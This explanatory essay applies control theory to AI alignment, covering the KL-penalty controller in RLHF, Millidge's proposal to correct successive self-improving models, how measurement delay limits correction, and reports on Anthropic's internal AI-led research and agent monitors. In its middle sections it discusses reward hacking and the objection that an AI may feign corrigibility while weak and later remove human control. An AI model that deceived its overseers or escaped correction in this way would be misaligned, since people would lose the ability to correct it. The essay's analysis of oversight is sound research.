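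Recalibration doesn't remove a bias in the labellers' choices. The labellers were told to penalise inaccurate summaries but not copied ones, and the models learned to copy whole sentences. The labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, though not to the article's first three sentences. For Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with the labellers 46 per cent of the time and with each other about 60 per cent of the time, while random guessing would give 25 per cent agreement.

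### A controller for drift

Ziegler and colleagues also wanted to keep the model close to the original, partly because the reward model's scores are reliable only for texts fairly similar to the original model's. They subtracted β log(π/ρ) from each score, where π and ρ are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to the text. On average, this penalty is β times the KL divergence between the two models.

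With a fixed β, runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted β to hold the divergence near a target:

e = (divergence − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β(1 + 0.1e)

One experiment used a target divergence of 8. If the divergence is 8.8, e is 0.1 and β rises by 1 per cent. If the divergence is 12, the limit reduces e from 0.5 to 0.2, and β rises by 2 per cent. Even at this maximum rate, β takes 35 updates to double.

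Ziegler and colleagues call the rule a proportional controller because each change in log β is roughly proportional to the error. But these changes add up, so β depends on the sum of all earlier errors, as in integral control, and stops changing only when the divergence equals the target.

The rule also lowers β when the divergence is below the target, which lets the model move further away, whereas a safety limit would act only when the divergence was too high. The software library PyTorch still offers the rule, and the documentation for its *AdaptiveKLController* explicitly describes this reduction in β.

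The controller regulates how far the model moves from the original, regardless of how its values change. Suppose the original model complies with 25 per cent of harmful requests. If we count only the choice between complying and refusing, a model that complies with 50 per cent and one that complies with 5 per cent both have a divergence of about 0.14 from the original, so the controller would respond to both in the same way.

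An accident reported by Ziegler and colleagues shows the same weakness. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, but the model stayed close to natural language. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write little else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop a run.

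Limiting drift can still be useful. The 2024 paper *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* used an adaptive penalty and discarded runs that ended with a divergence above 20, because larger values had tended to accompany repetitive reward hacking.

Many training recipes now fix β in advance, so the model drifts until the reward and the penalty balance. Some recipes for problems with checkable answers drop the penalty, because a program that checks answers doesn't become less accurate as the model changes. Direct preference optimisation, another common method, trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, usually with a fixed β.

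*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead sets β separately for each training example. It estimates the effect of a different β by mixing the scores that the current and reference models give to each token. For instance, averaging the two sets of scores approximates doubling β. Companies rarely publish full training recipes for their newest models, so it is unclear how often they use each approach.

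### Millidge's argument

These controllers stop working when training ends. Millidge's essay on recursive self-improvement proposes a loop that continues from one model to the next.

He assumes that errors compound. Each round of self-improvement may change a model's values in unforeseen ways, and the changed model then influences its successor. Anthropic's essay on AI-led research, *When AI builds itself*, contains a similar warning. The Decoder reports that Anthropic fears occasional misalignment could build up over successive rounds, becoming more common and harder to understand, until people could no longer control the models.

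Millidge next argues that no starting point can be accurate enough. In his spaceflight comparison, turbulence and small variations in thrust tilt the rocket slightly during launch, so it misses Mars by millions of kilometres. Better aim can't prevent this because nobody can predict the disturbances. He concludes that developers should keep measuring and correcting alignment, as spacecraft do with their course, instead of relying on giving the first model perfect values.

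Millidge accepts that feedback cannot correct a model that starts too far from its target, just as it cannot save a rocket launched at the ground, but thinks current models such as Claude may start close enough. If so, correction keeps the model near the target, where simple approximations of its behaviour are accurate enough to calculate the next correction. This works only while each disturbance is small, and the error bound for A-LQR has the same limitation.

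Millidge wants the sensors, such as evaluations and tools for reading a model's internals, to cover as many independent kinds of misalignment as possible. The actuators, such as fine-tuning and direct edits to the weights, need to cover the same kinds. Even then, the plan would lack a setpoint for alignment.

Millidge proposes pausing after each round of self-improvement so that the measurements and corrections can keep pace with it. He expects a round to take weeks or months if it involves retraining, which would leave time for people to take part. He also thinks a mostly aligned model should accept the pauses.

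Some readers doubted that feedback control adds much. One called it a useful reframing but estimated that human oversight and automated alignment research would make up more than 80 per cent of it. Another said that people on the forum had been raising these problems for over 15 years. Control theory's clearest contribution here is probably its analysis of delay.

### How delay limits correction

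Let x be a model's deviation from the target, and suppose that each round multiplies it by 1.2. The developers correct it using a measurement that is d rounds old:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k)

u(k) = −Kx(k−d)

Without delay, setting K to 1.2 removes the whole error in one round. With a delay of one round, the same K makes the error grow. If x starts at 1 and the first round has no correction, its next values are 1.2, 0.24, −1.15, −1.67, −0.62, 1.26 and 2.26. The corrections arrive after the error has changed, so they overshoot. The table shows which values of K bring the error to 0.

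| Delay in rounds | Values of K that work |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.2 to 0.27 |
| 5 or more | None |

K must be above 0.2 to outweigh the error's growth of 20 per cent a round, but with a long delay even a correction that weak overshoots. If each round multiplies the error by a, no value of K works unless the delay is shorter than 1/(a − 1) rounds. This limit is 10 rounds for a growth factor of 1.1 and two rounds for a factor of 1.5.

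Millidge suggests derivative control as a partial remedy. With K at 0.21 and a derivative gain of 0.1, the loop is stable even at a delay of five rounds, but its swings shrink by only about 1 per cent a round. A controller that is given the growth factor and stores its own inputs can do better by calculating the present error from the old measurement. But over five rounds, this calculation multiplies any measurement error by about 2.5.

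Pausing is more effective if developers can actually stop the process, because the error then doesn't grow while they measure it and the delay is effectively 0. They can also correct and remeasure the model repeatedly before the next round. Ziegler and colleagues followed the same principle on a much smaller scale when they paused for missing labels.

AI companies are now discussing a related kind of pause. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

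Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in response, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so a company could use it to make a model much better at AI research without changing its pretraining loss. Loss also measures capability, not alignment, so developers could use it to decide when to pause but would need other measurements to decide when to continue.

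### Objections to the spaceflight comparison

Spacecraft engineers know the equations of motion, but nobody knows the equivalent equations for AI self-improvement. One reader of Millidge's essay argued that finding them is the hard part and that control theory offers little help. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives this concern some support. It concludes that existing evidence is not enough to forecast the course of automated AI research, and that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

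Millidge replies that feedback works without an accurate model of the system, as long as corrections push in the right direction. This is a good reply when there is no delay. With K at 1.1, the loop in the example is stable for any growth factor between 0.1 and 2.1. But with a two-round delay and K at 0.4, it is stable only if the growth factor is below 1.4, and no K stabilizes it at 1.5 or above. Developers can therefore tolerate much more uncertainty about self-improvement if they can measure its effects quickly.

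The delay, counted in rounds of self-improvement, may also grow even if the tests stay the same. Suppose an evaluation takes four months and a round takes two. The delay is two rounds, and a K of 0.5 keeps the loop stable. If help from AI shortens each round to one month, the same evaluation causes a delay of four rounds, and the same K makes the loop unstable.

Another objection is that capabilities may change abruptly. Suppose developers can reduce x by at most 0.5 per round. If x jumps to 2, it falls to 1.9 and then 1.78. If it jumps to 3, it rises to 3.1 and then 3.22, even with the maximum correction each round. A pause would help here too, because six corrections of 0.5 before the next round would remove even an error of 3. But this works only if tests detect the jump and developers can still correct the model.

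The hardest objection is that Millidge may be answering the wrong argument. According to another reader, pessimists' main claim is that the first capable AI will already have the wrong goals, not that small errors will grow. On this view, the AI will be corrigible (willing to accept correction) only while it is too weak to resist, and its more capable successors will realise they could pursue their goals better by removing human control.

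In the example, corrections would therefore become less effective over time. Suppose K is 1, there is no delay, and the effect of correction halves every round. An error of 1 then falls to 0.2, 0.14 and 0.13, but begins to grow in the fourth round. Early correction removes most of the error, but an error first found in the fourth round keeps growing despite correction. If a weak model behaves well only because resistance would fail, evaluations of its behaviour may not detect the problem during the rounds when correction would work best.

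Millidge only partly answers this objection. His plan requires the first model to be aligned and corrigible, and he expects such a model to help preserve its own alignment. He doesn't explain how the plan would work if the model only appeared to be aligned and corrigible. The reader who raised the objection, unlike the pessimists, thinks that future AIs will probably keep doing what they say they will do.

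The same reader suggested reminding each AI that if it aligns its successor only with itself, later generations will drift away from its own values too. The reader gave this a 3 per cent chance of succeeding where other measures had failed, but thought it required little enough effort to be worth trying.

### How much AI already contributes to AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate computing power. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reported that in August Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development and collaborated on more than 90 per cent, but did none of it fully autonomously.

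Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of the work from a high-level prompt under human supervision, and collaborates on one if it does large parts of the work under close human direction (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*).

Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its records for July. Claude investigated how much AI had contributed to each task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. If both models misjudge AI's contribution in the same way, comparing their answers won't reveal the mistake.

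About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor screened their actions in advance and blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another monitor examined completed work. IT之家 reports that it flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week and sent the 50 with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, to human reviewers. These monitors may catch dangerous actions, but they don't measure whether the next model's values have drifted from the last one's.

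AI may speed up corrections as well as capability gains. In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents working on an alignment research problem recovered 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in a week. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also reports that Claude has improved at choosing the next step at difficult points in research. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026.

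Anthropic spent about 6 per cent of its AI research computing power on safety in a sample week in July. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12 per cent. KSL notes that these figures are conservative, because Anthropic counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to AI (reported in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

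Measurements can already lag behind this pace. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by that date, although METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. The Next Web reported that the length of tasks AI can complete alone was doubling roughly every four months, so this 16-week delay was almost one doubling period.

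Outsiders have little evidence for estimating the dynamics. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying it could help competitors. METR and Anthropic's researchers had access to that evidence and were still uncertain how to interpret it.
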